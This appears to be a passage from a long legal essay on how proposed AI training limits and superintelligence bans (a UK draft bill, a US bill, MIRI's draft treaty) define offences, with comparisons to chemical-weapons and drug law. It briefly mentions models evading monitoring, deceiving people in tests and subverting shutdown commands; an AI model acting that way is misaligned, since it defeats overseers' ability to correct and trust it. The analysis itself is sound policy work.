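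Companies cannot directly compare their average loss per token. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic divides text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers this average. Suppose two companies' models predict a paragraph equally well, each with a total loss of 60. One company splits the paragraph into 50 tokens and reports 1.2, while the other splits it into 75 and reports 0.8. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this difference. The companies would also need to use the same test documents, but OpenAI took its test documents from its internal code.

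Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but found three drawbacks in using it as a limit. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives the details.

The measure misses what models gain from reinforcement learning. These OpenAI models show how large the gap can be:

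| Model | Pretraining loss | Overall capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Nearly the same as o1 | 127 |
| o1 | Nearly the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is more capable. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that o3 scored 22 points more than GPT-4o despite having roughly the same loss.

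Kaplan also considered the measure easy to game. A company could, at almost no cost, adjust its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. A limit on pretraining alone would also encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that do not do what people intend. Alongside loss, he would track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

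Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of gaming. A model built never to output the letter Z would assign zero probability to any token containing one, so its loss would be infinite on any test document with a Z, however capable it was otherwise. Auditors would notice that trick, but a company might have an honest reason to change how it splits text or to train its model to predict several tokens at once. Larsen and colleagues admit it may be "genuinely quite unclear" what counts as gaming. They still favour the proposal, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance, because companies could amend the standard as problems appeared.

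Companies can improve a voluntary standard in that way, but a criminal law needs to settle such questions before anyone acts. If the offence covered only models with a recorded loss below 0.7, a company could easily evade it. If it also covered models whose developers had "artificially" raised the loss, an engineer who changed how her company split text could not be sure whether she had committed a crime. Requiring proof that she meant to evade the limit would protect her, but it would also make prosecution harder. The proposal is more promising as a trigger for inspections than as the definition of a crime.

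### What an engineer can know before the run ends

Anyone who has seen the plan for an ordinary pretraining run can calculate its total FLOP before it starts and compare that with the legal threshold. The run for the 400-billion-parameter model in the example crosses the EU's threshold on the twelfth day, after about 4.2 trillion tokens. An engineer who watches the token count can tell when the run is about to cross the threshold and ask her employer to stop.

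Many of the people who work on a training run have not seen the plan for it. AI companies usually keep the amount of computation they use for training secret from competitors, as IT之家 notes. A night-shift technician may know that 25,000 chips are busy, but not whether they are training a model or answering customers' questions, or when the job will finish. A contractor who writes maths problems for reinforcement learning knows even less. An offence that required knowledge of the amount of computation would protect both workers and apply mostly to the people who approved the run.

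It is also not always clear when a training run ends. A participant in the forum thread thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic both continue pretraining existing models. Suppose an engineer finishes a run at 9 × 10^25 FLOP, and six months later another team adds 2 × 10^25 to the same model, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10^26. She did most of the training, but the model was still below the 10^26 threshold when she stopped. Under a fair law, her liability would have to depend on what she knew or intended about the later training.

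A limit on loss would give her somewhat less warning. Engineers can forecast a large model's loss from smaller models and measure it during training, but new methods can make a forecast wrong. Between 2022 and 2025, the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year, according to Cotra and colleagues, and since February 2026 it has fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year. Anyone relying on the older trend would have expected the company to reach a given limit years later than it probably will.

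An offence defined by what the model could do would give her the least warning. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* reports that researchers have learned to predict pretraining performance from scale, but not performance on practical tasks.

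## How do proposals to ban superintelligence define the offence?

Most proposals to ban superintelligence define the forbidden system by what it could do, so an engineer gets little warning that she is about to build one. Some proposals therefore also restrict precursors, meaning resources, capabilities or research aims that lead towards superintelligence. A court can examine a precursor before any superintelligence exists, but restricting precursors also affects people who have no wish to build superintelligence.

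In 2023, Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, and Akash Wasil proposed a treaty whose main rule was a worldwide cap on the computation used to train an AI model. A British bill, an American bill and a draft agreement between states have since taken different approaches, and would treat the same piece of work very differently.

Suppose an engineer in London works for a company that checks other companies' software. She is improving a coding agent, an AI system that reads and writes programs with little supervision. It looks for security flaws so that customers can fix them. She trains it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it each time it proves a flaw is real by breaking into a test copy of the customer's program. On a test with 200 known flaws, its score rises from 60 to 120. Her customers are safer, but a criminal could use the same skill to attack them.

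### The British definition

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the British parliament on 8 September 2026. ControlAI wrote the text with support from a parliamentary lawyer, Daniel Greenberg, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Private members' bills like this one seldom become law without the government's backing (MLex, 2026, *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group*). The government refused to back it because it did not consider a ban the "right approach", although it was exploring narrower action on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). More than 70 MPs and peers then asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

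An earlier draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, sets out the offences in full. Its definition of superintelligence is almost identical to the introduced bill's, as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Both versions restrict precursors and create criminal offences, though some of the finer wording may have changed between May and September.

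The draft starts with a broad definition of an AI system, as the EU and California do. It covers any system that can adapt its behaviour, in response to inputs or its surroundings, in ways its developers did not fully specify in advance. The hospital's X-ray tool probably qualifies, because nobody wrote down how it should treat each report. The practical consequence for the hospital is that ministers would have to prescribe precautions for people who develop AI systems, and ignoring them without a reasonable excuse would be an offence. But the burden must be proportionate to the risk, so the regulations should require almost nothing of the researcher.

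The draft defines superintelligence by its power over the state, as an AI system that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities, meaning the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The definition does not mention human intelligence, so it avoids the disputes about what that is.

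However, the draft bill's definition of superintelligence does not require a system to act independently. Suppose a company writes targeting software that would let a hostile navy's submarines slip past British ships. The software can only aim torpedoes, but it might seriously damage national security by making the armed forces ineffective, so the definition, read literally, covers it. Sobel's earlier amendment would not have covered it. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, that amendment defined superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security", escape human oversight and upend international stability. A system had to be able to do all three, whereas the bill has a longer list of verbs joined by "or", so a system needs to meet only one.

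It would also be hard to prove that a new system meets the definition. Testers can measure how often a model breaks into a computer, but they can't directly test whether it could displace the government. An expert witness would have to infer from the available tests what the system could do to a police force or an army, and the other side's expert could draw a different conclusion.

### Precursors

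ControlAI's drafters seem to have anticipated this difficulty, because most of the bill concerns three types of precursor.

| Precursor | What the draft lists | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Resource | Computing capacity on hardware designed mainly to speed up AI work | Designated suppliers must record who uses it, how much and why; any supplier must report a suspected offence |
| Skill | Attacking computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money, developing high-risk technology | Work designed to improve a skill materially counts as facilitating superintelligence |
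| Accelerant | Automating AI research and development | Intentional work towards it is an offence |

The draft sets no compute threshold for any of its crimes. It uses computing power only to help officials decide where to look, and a supplier that neglects its records faces a civil penalty. Leaving out a threshold makes sense if efficient training methods are a concern, because a company cannot escape the offence by using fewer FLOP. But it also means that small developers cannot use a FLOP count to confirm that they are not committing a crime.

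A person commits the offence by intentionally engaging in activities designed to develop a superintelligent system or facilitate its development. These are defined to include activities designed to produce "a material improvement in an ASI precursor skill", where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. A prosecutor therefore only has to prove that an engineer set out to materially improve one of the listed skills, not that she wanted superintelligence or that her system was close to it. A convicted individual can receive any sentence up to life imprisonment, and a company can be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

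One of the listed skills is gaining unauthorised access to computer systems independently, meaning without meaningful human direction. The engineer rewarded her agent for breaking in by itself. The definition concerns what the agent is able to do, and the agent could attack a stranger's network in the same way, so it would not help her that her customers had authorised every break-in. Her good purpose would not help either, because the draft rules out the defence that an activity was meant to produce benefits, followed a voluntary code of practice, or was a by-product of other research.

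She would therefore probably be guilty, and the clause is clear enough that a lawyer could have told her so in advance. She could object that it is too broad, because companies need tools like hers to find flaws before attackers do. Someone who favours the ban could reply that an uncontrollable system would need the same skill at breaking into computers, and that nobody can teach an agent to attack only test copies. The law would still treat a security engineer as a suspect in the same crime as someone trying to build a machine to overthrow the government.

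The rule on automated research is easier to avoid. It covers AI that carries out AI research "with material autonomy", meaning the AI shapes the aims or methods of the work and no person has specified or approved them before each material stage. Because the draft does not require the person to understand what they approve, a laboratory would stay within the law if its staff approved whatever the AI suggested at every stage, even if the AI did nearly all the work.

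### What counts as a material improvement

A colleague of the engineer has no interest in security and trains the same agent to write tidier code. Afterwards, the agent finds 66 of the 200 flaws instead of 60, because a system that is better at analysing programs also detects more of their mistakes.

Whether that improvement is "material" could decide whether he is a criminal. The draft calls an improvement material if an expert in evaluating AI would consider it "a meaningful increase" in the system's capacity. This mostly replaces one adjective with another and asks a hypothetical expert to apply it. For a system that finds about 30% of flaws, chance alone produces a typical variation of about

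√(200 × 0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 6.5 flaws

from one set of 200 flaws to the next. One expert might dismiss the six extra flaws as noise. Another might point out that the agent had improved on several other tests as well, and that small gains add up over a year of updates. Ministers may publish thresholds, but the draft treats them as evidence and not as conclusive, so a developer who stayed below one could still face a charge.

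The definition also applies only "for the purposes of" the section on precautions. The sections that carry a life sentence use the defined phrase without defining it. A court would almost certainly give it the same meaning throughout, but it is strange to leave that to a court for one of the gravest offences in law.

### Recklessness

The colleague did not design his work to improve hacking, so a prosecutor would have to rely on recklessness. Under the draft, a person acts recklessly if there was a substantial risk that their work could develop or facilitate superintelligence, and they either failed to give that risk due consideration or went ahead anyway. The test also requires that a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would have acted differently.

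English criminal law usually calls a person reckless only if they were aware of the risk. The draft is stricter, because never having thought about superintelligence may itself count as failing to give it due consideration. It also presumes a substantial risk wherever the person's activities resulted in, or were "materially connected with", a material improvement in a listed skill. If the six extra flaws count as a material improvement, the draft presumes that tidying code created a substantial risk of facilitating superintelligence. The colleague would have to argue that a reasonable programmer would have done the same, which is hard to establish because programmers have little experience of judging that risk.

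If the developer had also ignored one of the prescribed precautions, and that failure was materially connected with the risk, the court could treat it as proof of recklessness unless he produced evidence to the contrary. This rule gives him better warning, provided the precautions are specific. If a regulation told developers to filter working attack programs out of their training data, he could comply and prove that he had. The draft requires rules on filtering data and on what training may reward. It also requires rules on abilities that are "reasonably liable to produce transferable gains" in the listed skills, and general programming ability is surely one of those.

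Much of the offence depends on regulations that do not exist. The Home Secretary must list the four skills in regulations before they have legal effect, and can add others if both Houses of Parliament approve. Until ministers also publish the precautions, a programmer cannot learn from the Act which steps would protect him.

The draft also contains drafting errors that a court would have to correct. The section that sets the fine for ignoring precautions refers to an offence in section 13(7), but the offence is in section 13(9), and section 13(7) requires the minister to review a risk assessment. British judges can correct an obvious drafting mistake, but they are more reluctant when the correction exposes a defendant to punishment.

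### Three conditions joined by "and"

The draft extends liability beyond the people who run a project. It treats an individual as having committed another person's offence if they are "wholly or partly responsible" for it or participate in activities that contribute to it. This could include a technician who keeps the chips running or an electrician who wired the building.

Such a person has a defence if they can show three things:

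- they had no intention of taking part in activities that would or might amount or contribute to an offence
- they could not reasonably have known that they were doing so
- they took all reasonable steps to make sure that they were not

The word "and" joins the conditions, so the defendant has to meet all of them. Suppose the technician's employer told her the chips were running a weather model. She had no guilty intention and could not have known the truth. But she never asked to see any documents, and the prosecution argues that a careful person would have. If the court agrees, she has no defence, although she is innocent in any ordinary sense. Her lawyer's best reply would be that she had no reason to be suspicious, so there were no reasonable steps for her to take. A court might accept that, but then the last condition adds very little to the one before it.

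If the defence used "or" instead of "and", it would be too generous. A contractor who suspected the truth and deliberately avoided finding out could rely on it by showing only that he had not intended to break the law. The drafters' wording prevents this, but it disadvantages junior staff.

The words "would or might" narrow the defence further. The security engineer knows that better hacking might contribute to an offence, so she fails the first two conditions however careful she has been. The draft also requires the defendant "to show" these things, which seems to put the burden of proof on her. To protect the presumption of innocence, British courts have sometimes read such wording in other statutes as requiring the accused only to raise some evidence, which the prosecution must then disprove. They might well do the same here, given the length of the possible sentence.

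When sentencing a junior technician, judges would have to consider her role, her control over the work and any steps she took to reduce the risk. The draft also promises schemes to protect whistleblowers and people who report their own accidents. These provisions would probably keep the technician out of prison, but a jury could still convict her of an offence that carries a life sentence.

### Match or exceed

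US Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. They have since published the full text and a section-by-section summary (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026).

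Sanders and Casar's bill has two definitions of superintelligence, and a system need meet only one. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary from the day of the announcement, gives a very broad version of the first. It covers any system whose abilities "match or exceed" those of humans over a wide range of mental work, or that somebody could easily modify to reach that level. They had apparently narrowed this definition by the time they introduced the bill, since Stan describes a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and ABC News also refers to one that exceeds human ability.

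Neither version specifies which humans the system has to beat. If a model outperforms the median adult at nine of ten kinds of mental work and the leading specialists at three, it is superintelligent under either wording when compared with the median adult, but falls well short of "most" when compared with specialists. The result also depends on how testers divide the work. If they split mathematics into six subjects and treat law as one, a model that is good at mathematics will do better.

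If the comparison is with the median adult, the strongest models of 2026 arguably meet the first definition already, because they translate, write software, solve mathematical problems and answer medical questions better than most people. A company that advertised its model as the equal of a human professional in most office work would come close to admitting the offence if the definition says "match", but a prosecutor would need more evidence if it says "exceeds".

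The bill's structure, however, suggests a narrower meaning. Its sponsors would ban superintelligence permanently but only pause work on the most advanced AI systems. If today's best models counted as superintelligence, the pause would have almost nothing left to cover. A court could also consider the word's ordinary meaning, as the Supreme Court did with "chemical weapon" in *Bond*. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains that "superintelligence" usually refers to a theoretical AI beyond both current models and artificial general intelligence (AI that could reason as well as a person). These are good arguments, and existing models probably fall outside the permanent ban, but a company that kept selling one would be relying on a judge to accept those arguments.

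The second definition covers a system that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Like the British definition, it concerns power, but its threshold is much higher, and no existing model plausibly meets it. The September summary had weakened it with the example of "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". Something much less powerful than a threat to humanity, such as a network of convincing fake news sites, might undermine a government.

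### The pause and the penalties

The pause is much easier to apply because it covers systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, a figure that an engineer can estimate from her company's training plan. The bill is less clear about when the pause would end. Stan reports that it would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. A laboratory that wanted to resume work after the rules were published would also have to know whether the department was fully staffed. An end date, or a formal notice from the department, would remove the doubt.

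Suppose the London engineer worked in Texas. If the model behind her coding agent took 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train, the agent would be an advanced system, and improving it would probably count as development, which she would have to stop. If the model took 9 × 10^24 operations, the pause would not apply to her, even if this agent was better at hacking than the first.

The bill's sponsors have described its treatment of precursors to superintelligence in several ways. According to Roll Call, Casar highlighted a ban on systems that display "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Examples include the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify a system's own functions. Yet Stan reports that the section-by-section summary lists self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*,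 published by Sen. Bernie Sanders's office on 3 September, describes the permanent ban as covering systems with dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands. The summary released with it would instead have the new department supervise the removal of such abilities, including the ability to carry out unauthorised cyberattacks.

A developer needs to know which of these descriptions is right. If a precursor makes a system illegal, many existing models could be illegal, since researchers have often observed models deceiving people in tests. If a precursor only triggers supervision, a developer who finds one should report it to the department. The engineer's work would then lead to an inspection, and she would have little reason to fear prison.

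An individual could receive up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", presumably forced dissolution. The penalties in their summary apply to anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the bans and pauses. Circumvention is hard to distinguish from compliance when the law sets a numerical threshold. A company that planned a run of 2 × 10^25 operations and cut it to 9 × 10^24 after reading the law would comply, but a suspicious prosecutor might call the change circumvention, particularly if the company used a more efficient method to get the same model. The summary does not mention any requirement of knowledge or intent, although federal courts often read one into criminal statutes that lack it.

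### A presumption about unauthorised training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival, has drafted an agreement between states. Both the version it published in November 2025 and an online version place the obligations on governments, and each government would set penalties for individuals in its own law.

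MIRI's draft agreement sets limits on training compute at 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. States would forbid training above the higher limit and closely monitor training between the two. If a developer breaches the limits without authorisation, the agreement presumes that the training aims at superintelligence. An inspector who finds an unauthorised run therefore does not have to prove what the finished model could have done or what its developers intended.

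These limits are far lower than the American ones. A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second takes about 6,900 hours to reach 10^22 FLOP, which costs about $14,000 at $2 an hour. Reaching 10^24 costs about $1.4 million. A start-up or a university department could afford either amount. The hospital researcher used about 6 × 10^18 FLOP, so she could repeat her fine-tuning more than 1,600 times before reaching the lower limit.

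The London engineer is closer to it. Her employer gave her 40 chips for a week:

40 × (4 × 10^14) × 604,800 seconds ≈ 9.7 × 10^21 FLOP

Counting only her own run, she is just below the limit. An eighth day would take her over the limit, to 1.1 × 10^22. She can calculate this on the first morning and stop in time, which she could not do under a rule about material improvements.

The presumption makes sense between governments, where a breach usually leads to an inspection or a diplomatic protest. In a criminal trial, it would require a court to accept that a start-up training a model to forecast crop yields meant to build superintelligence. European judges allow presumptions against a defendant within reasonable limits and usually expect the accused to be able to rebut them. American courts are stricter about presumptions that relieve the prosecution of proving part of the offence. A national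 legislature could avoid the problem by making unauthorised training above the limit a crime in its own right. The start-up would then be guilty of the unauthorised training, and the prosecution would not have to prove that it meant to build superintelligence.

Both versions of MIRI's draft agreement also restrict research, because a better algorithm could let somebody build a dangerous model within the limits. The research clause in the online version is broader, while the November report concentrates on work that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. The difference matters a good deal to individuals, because research can't be measured in a unit like the FLOP. Under the broader clause, a student who publishes a cheaper way to train small models might commit an offence, even if only hospitals used it. The narrower clause would at least require a prosecutor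 to connect the paper with superintelligence or with evading inspections.

Researchers often learn only later where an idea leads. A student might post a paper on compressing hospital models with no way of knowing that her technique would make frontier models three times cheaper. She would be much safer under a clause that named the forbidden lines of research than under one that described what they could lead to. Courts in the United States would also examine a restriction on publishing her paper with particular care because it affects speech.

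The three texts would treat the security engineer as follows.

| Text | Is her work forbidden? | What the answer depends on | Longest prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| British draft | Probably | Whether she set out to improve a listed skill materially | Life |
| American bill | Yes during the pause if the underlying model took at least 10^25 operations; otherwise unclear | The size of the underlying model and the legal effect of precursors | 20 years |
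| MIRI's agreement | Not by the FLOP limits; possibly by the research clause | Whether she applies a known training method or invents a better one | Set by each state |

If Britain and the United States both enacted their bills, a developer could face life imprisonment in London for work that was lawful in Texas. Another developer, who used 2 × 10^25 operations on a model of protein structures that had none of the listed skills, could be punished in Texas for work that was lawful in London.

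### Can a ban defined by its outcome act in time?

Katalina Hernández, who has written about the legal side of AI safety, argues that a ban defined by its outcome cannot be enforced in time. If the law forbids a system that humans cannot control, the authorities can be sure somebody has broken it only once such a system exists, and by then a prosecution would be pointless. On this view, a useful ban has to specify the earlier conduct it forbids. TsviBT, another online writer, replied that law uses fuzzy definitions all the time.

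The reply is correct but incomplete. Courts routinely apply words like "reasonable" and "dishonest", and the European Court of Human Rights accepts grey areas at the edge of an offence. Criminal law can also apply before any harm occurs. A court can convict a man of attempted murder for poisoning his rival's tea, even if the rival never drinks it. Similarly, a state could prosecute a company that announced a plan to build superintelligence and then began training it. Hernández's argument is too strong if it means that a law can never punish people for working towards a forbidden outcome.

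But the offence of attempted murder works well because everybody knows what death is and what poison does. In an AI case, experts may disagree about what superintelligence is and how likely a particular training run was to produce it. A company that openly wants to build superintelligence might be convicted on its own words, but another company could do the same training and say it wanted a better office assistant. The prosecutor would then have to prove what the model would have become, which is the difficulty Hernández identified.

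TsviBT's reply mainly addresses clarity and leaves the question of timing open. It also suits regulation better than criminal law. A fuzzy definition may be the best one available where officials can suspend a training run while people argue about it. The British draft lets a minister order someone to stop an activity if the minister reasonably believes that the person is likely to breach the Act and that the activity creates a material risk of contributing to superintelligence. The order must identify the activity, so an engineer who receives one knows what she has to stop doing. The maximum penalty for disobeying is two years in prison.

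Vague words in criminal law also usually become clearer with use. Juries have judged dangerous driving for decades, and most drivers have a fair idea of what it means. Courts could not clarify a ban on superintelligence through its central cases, because the ban is meant to prevent any from occurring. They would interpret it through prosecutions of people on the margins, such as the programmer with six extra flaws.

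Hernández's argument is therefore stronger when an offence carries 20 years or life in prison. A fuzzy definition of superintelligence can be used to set out a treaty's purpose and when officials may intervene. A prison sentence needs to rest on conduct that people can recognise while they are doing it, such as training above 10^24 FLOP without permission or continuing after an order to stop. The British drafters partly achieved this by listing skills. The security engineer can tell that the list covers her, but her colleague cannot tell whether it covers him until an expert has looked at his results.

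## How do weapons and drug laws punish people without naming every item?

An offence can be clear enough to enforce without a list, although the British draft's list of skills does give the security engineer a clear warning. Courts have imprisoned people for possessing chemical weapons that no treaty or statute names. Drug laws began with lists, but chemists kept inventing substances that were not on them, so some countries added broader offences.

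### A weapon defined by its purpose

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. That includes household bleach and many medicines. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless it is intended for a purpose the Convention permits and its type and quantity fit that purpose. The permitted purposes include industry, agriculture, research, medicine and protection against chemical weapons.

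Whether a toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon depends on its intended purpose. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* calls this the general purpose criterion. A waterworks that keeps ten tonnes of chlorine to disinfect drinking water has no chemical weapon, but a man who keeps one cylinder to release on a crowded train does. The gas is the same in both cases, so a prosecutor has to prove what the man meant to do with it. Quantity can help to prove purpose. A university that says it studies antidotes to a nerve agent might need a few grams of the agent, but having a tonne would be evidence against its claim.

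The Convention also lists chemicals in three schedules. States chose them for their toxicity, history of use in warfare and commercial utility, according to *Fundamental Provisions* by NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty. The schedules mainly determine which factories must make declarations and accept inspections. A chemical such as chlorine can be a weapon without appearing on any of them. The Novichok nerve agent that attackers used in the English city of Salisbury in 2018 was not on the schedules, but using it as a weapon was already forbidden. States added Novichok agents to the first schedule the following year.

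Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each state to prohibit people on its territory from doing what the treaty forbids states to do, and to enact penal legislation (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, *Article VII National Implementation Measures*). By August 2025, 166 of the 193 member states had reported implementing laws, and 130 of those had laws covering all the initial measures the treaty requires (OPCW, 2025). Many legislatures have therefore turned this open definition into criminal law, although these figures do not measure how often states enforce it.

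An AI treaty modelled on this one would probably protect the hospital researcher, since medicine and research would be permitted purposes, while the test clause has none.

### The poisoned door knob

The United States implemented the Convention with a statute that uses almost the same definition. Anyone who knowingly possesses or uses a chemical weapon can go to prison for any number of years, or for life if somebody dies. The Supreme Court case *Bond v. United States* shows what can happen when a legislature copies a treaty's wording into a criminal offence.

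Carol Anne Bond was a microbiologist in Pennsylvania. In 2006 she learned that her closest friend, Myrlinda Haynes, was pregnant and that the father was Bond's husband. Bond stole an arsenic-based compound from the chemical manufacturer where she worked and ordered from Amazon some potassium dichromate, which photographers use in printing. Both can kill in high enough doses, but nobody disputed that she meant only to give Haynes an uncomfortable rash.

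At least 24 times over about seven months, Bond spread the chemicals on Haynes's car door, mailbox and door knob. They were easy to see, and Haynes avoided them every time but once, when she burned her thumb slightly and rinsed it with water. She called the local police repeatedly, but they did nothing. Postal inspectors eventually put up cameras, which filmed Bond stealing an envelope from the mailbox and stuffing potassium dichromate into the car's muffler.

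Federal prosecutors charged Bond with stealing mail and with possessing and using a chemical weapon. She pleaded guilty to two chemical weapon counts, according to the American Society of International Law, and received a six-year prison sentence, according to the New York Times. She kept the right to appeal and argued that the US Constitution leaves local crimes like hers to the individual states. The government first replied that a private person could not raise that argument. It later abandoned this position, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that she could raise it.

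In 2014 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the lower court's judgment, although the government had a strong case on the statute's wording. Bond's chemicals were toxic, and assaulting a rival is not a peaceful purpose. Six justices reversed by reading the statute narrowly. They found it ambiguous because the definition reached improbably far beyond the term "chemical weapon", the consequences of such a broad reading were serious, and they saw no reason for it in a treaty about warfare and terrorism. Nobody would ordinarily describe what Bond did as combat. The Court added that, on the government's reading, a parent who thought of killing the children's goldfish with a few drops of vinegar would be guilty of possessing a chemical weapon.

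Those six justices would not read a federal statute as covering ordinary local crime unless Congress had clearly indicated this. Pennsylvania already had laws against assault, reckless endangerment and harassment. The Court did not decide what the Convention itself covered, but it doubted that the countries that ratified it cared about anything like Bond's assault.

Justice Scalia agreed that Bond should win, but thought the statute plainly covered her. He and two colleagues would have held that Congress had no constitutional power to punish her under the treaty, as the Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States* (2014) explains. He complained that the majority had made a merely broad law "broad and unintelligible", because people would now have to weigh all the circumstances to know whether they had committed a felony. He gave the example of somebody putting kitchen detergent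 into a neighbourhood water fountain.

The statute has survived so far, despite his prediction that it would not. The following year, a federal appeals court upheld a chemical weapon conviction, ruling that the statute still covered the defendant's conduct after *Bond* (FindLaw's *US v. Kimber* (2015)). The defendant, a pharmacist, had spread mercury in a hospital cafeteria, where it could have harmed anyone who ate there.

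A court would find it much harder to narrow the test clause in the same way. The ordinary meaning of "weapon" excludes a few irritating grains on a door knob, but most people would call the hospital researcher's work an AI project. Much of the reasoning in the door knob case also rested on concern for the powers of the individual states, which does not arise in a country like France.

### Drugs named one by one

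The 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs defines a drug as any substance listed in its Schedule I or II, such as heroin, cocaine or codeine. Subject to its constitution, each state must punish people who intentionally produce, possess or trade in these drugs in breach of the treaty. Serious offences must carry adequate punishment, particularly imprisonment. A chemist can usually determine whether a powder contains a listed substance, so courts seldom have to decide what "drug" means.

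States can add a drug without renegotiating the treaty. A government or the World Health Organization (WHO) notifies the United Nations of a new substance. The WHO then assesses whether people are liable to abuse it as they do the listed drugs, with similar ill effects. If so, it can recommend a schedule, and the Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a UN body of 53 states, votes on the recommendation. States then have to update their national lists to match.

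Listing a new drug takes time, because somebody has to notice the substance and gather evidence that it is harmful. A chemist who tracks the listing process can move a few atoms on a listed molecule and sell the result before officials list that too. The schedules cover the salts of listed drugs and many simple variants, but they cannot cover every molecule with a similar effect. Under the legality principle, a later listing does not make the earlier sales a crime.

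Britain's Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 also lists the drugs it controls. In *Chapman & Ors, R v (Rev 1)* (2017), the Court of Appeal called the process of adding substances cumbersome and said it encouraged producers to invent new drugs or slightly alter old ones "to stay ahead of the game". In June 2017, the government added 29 drugs, including a synthetic opioid and 16 relatives of common sedatives, according to the Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018).

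### Drugs that resemble listed drugs

In 1986, the US Congress passed the Analogue Act, which treats a substance as a listed drug if it is similar enough to one and somebody intends people to consume it. The Act describes three features of an analogue:

- a chemical structure "substantially similar" to that of a drug in one of the two strictest schedules
- a stimulant, depressant or hallucinogenic effect substantially similar to, or greater than, that of such a drug
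- a seller who claims or intends that it has such an effect

Because the word "or" joins these features, the Act, read literally, might cover a drink with a strong enough stimulant effect, whatever its chemistry. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the government accepted for that case that it had to prove both a similar structure and an actual, claimed or intended effect.

Stephen McFadden supplied a video store in Charlottesville, Virginia, with white powders known as "bath salts". He sold them under names such as "Speed" and "The New Up" and compared them to cocaine and crystal meth. Some labels read "not for human consumption", and others claimed the product contained no analogues of certain listed drugs. At his trial he argued that he had not known the law regulated his powders. The judge told the jury it was enough if McFadden had knowingly distributed a substance with the relevant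 effect and intended people to consume it.

The US Supreme Court held that this was not enough, according to the judgment on FindLaw. The prosecution had to prove that McFadden knew he was dealing with a controlled substance. It could show that he knew the law controlled the powder, even if he did not know what was in it. Or it could show that he knew which substance he was selling, including the features that made it an analogue, even if he had never heard of the Act. The Court sent the case back for the appeals court to decide whether the judge's error had made any difference.

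McFadden also argued that the Act would be unconstitutionally vague unless the Court adopted his stricter test of knowledge. The Court replied that the statute was unambiguous, and that a knowledge requirement reduces vagueness in any case. It did not rule on a direct challenge to the words "substantially similar".

The knowledge requirement protects a courier who honestly believes he is carrying bath salts. It does much less for a chemist who knows her molecule exactly and wonders whether a jury will find it similar enough to a listed one. Like the hospital researcher, she knows all the facts and may still have to guess at the legal result. Chief Justice Roberts, who agreed with most of the judgment, doubted that knowing a substance's identity should be enough. He pointed out that dextromethorphan and hydrocodone are both cough suppressants that people also take for pleasure, and challenged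 readers to say which of them is a controlled substance. (It is hydrocodone.)

The Analogue Act at least gives a jury a known drug, such as cocaine, to compare with the new one. A chemist can draw the two molecules side by side, and a witness can describe what the known drug does to people. A jury applying a ban on superintelligence would have no known superintelligence to compare with the defendant's system.

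### Any substance that affects the mind

The UK's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 covers any substance that can affect a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. It exempts alcohol, tobacco, caffeine, food, medicinal products and drugs already controlled under the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971. Producing or supplying a psychoactive substance carries up to seven years in prison, but possessing one for personal use is legal outside prison.

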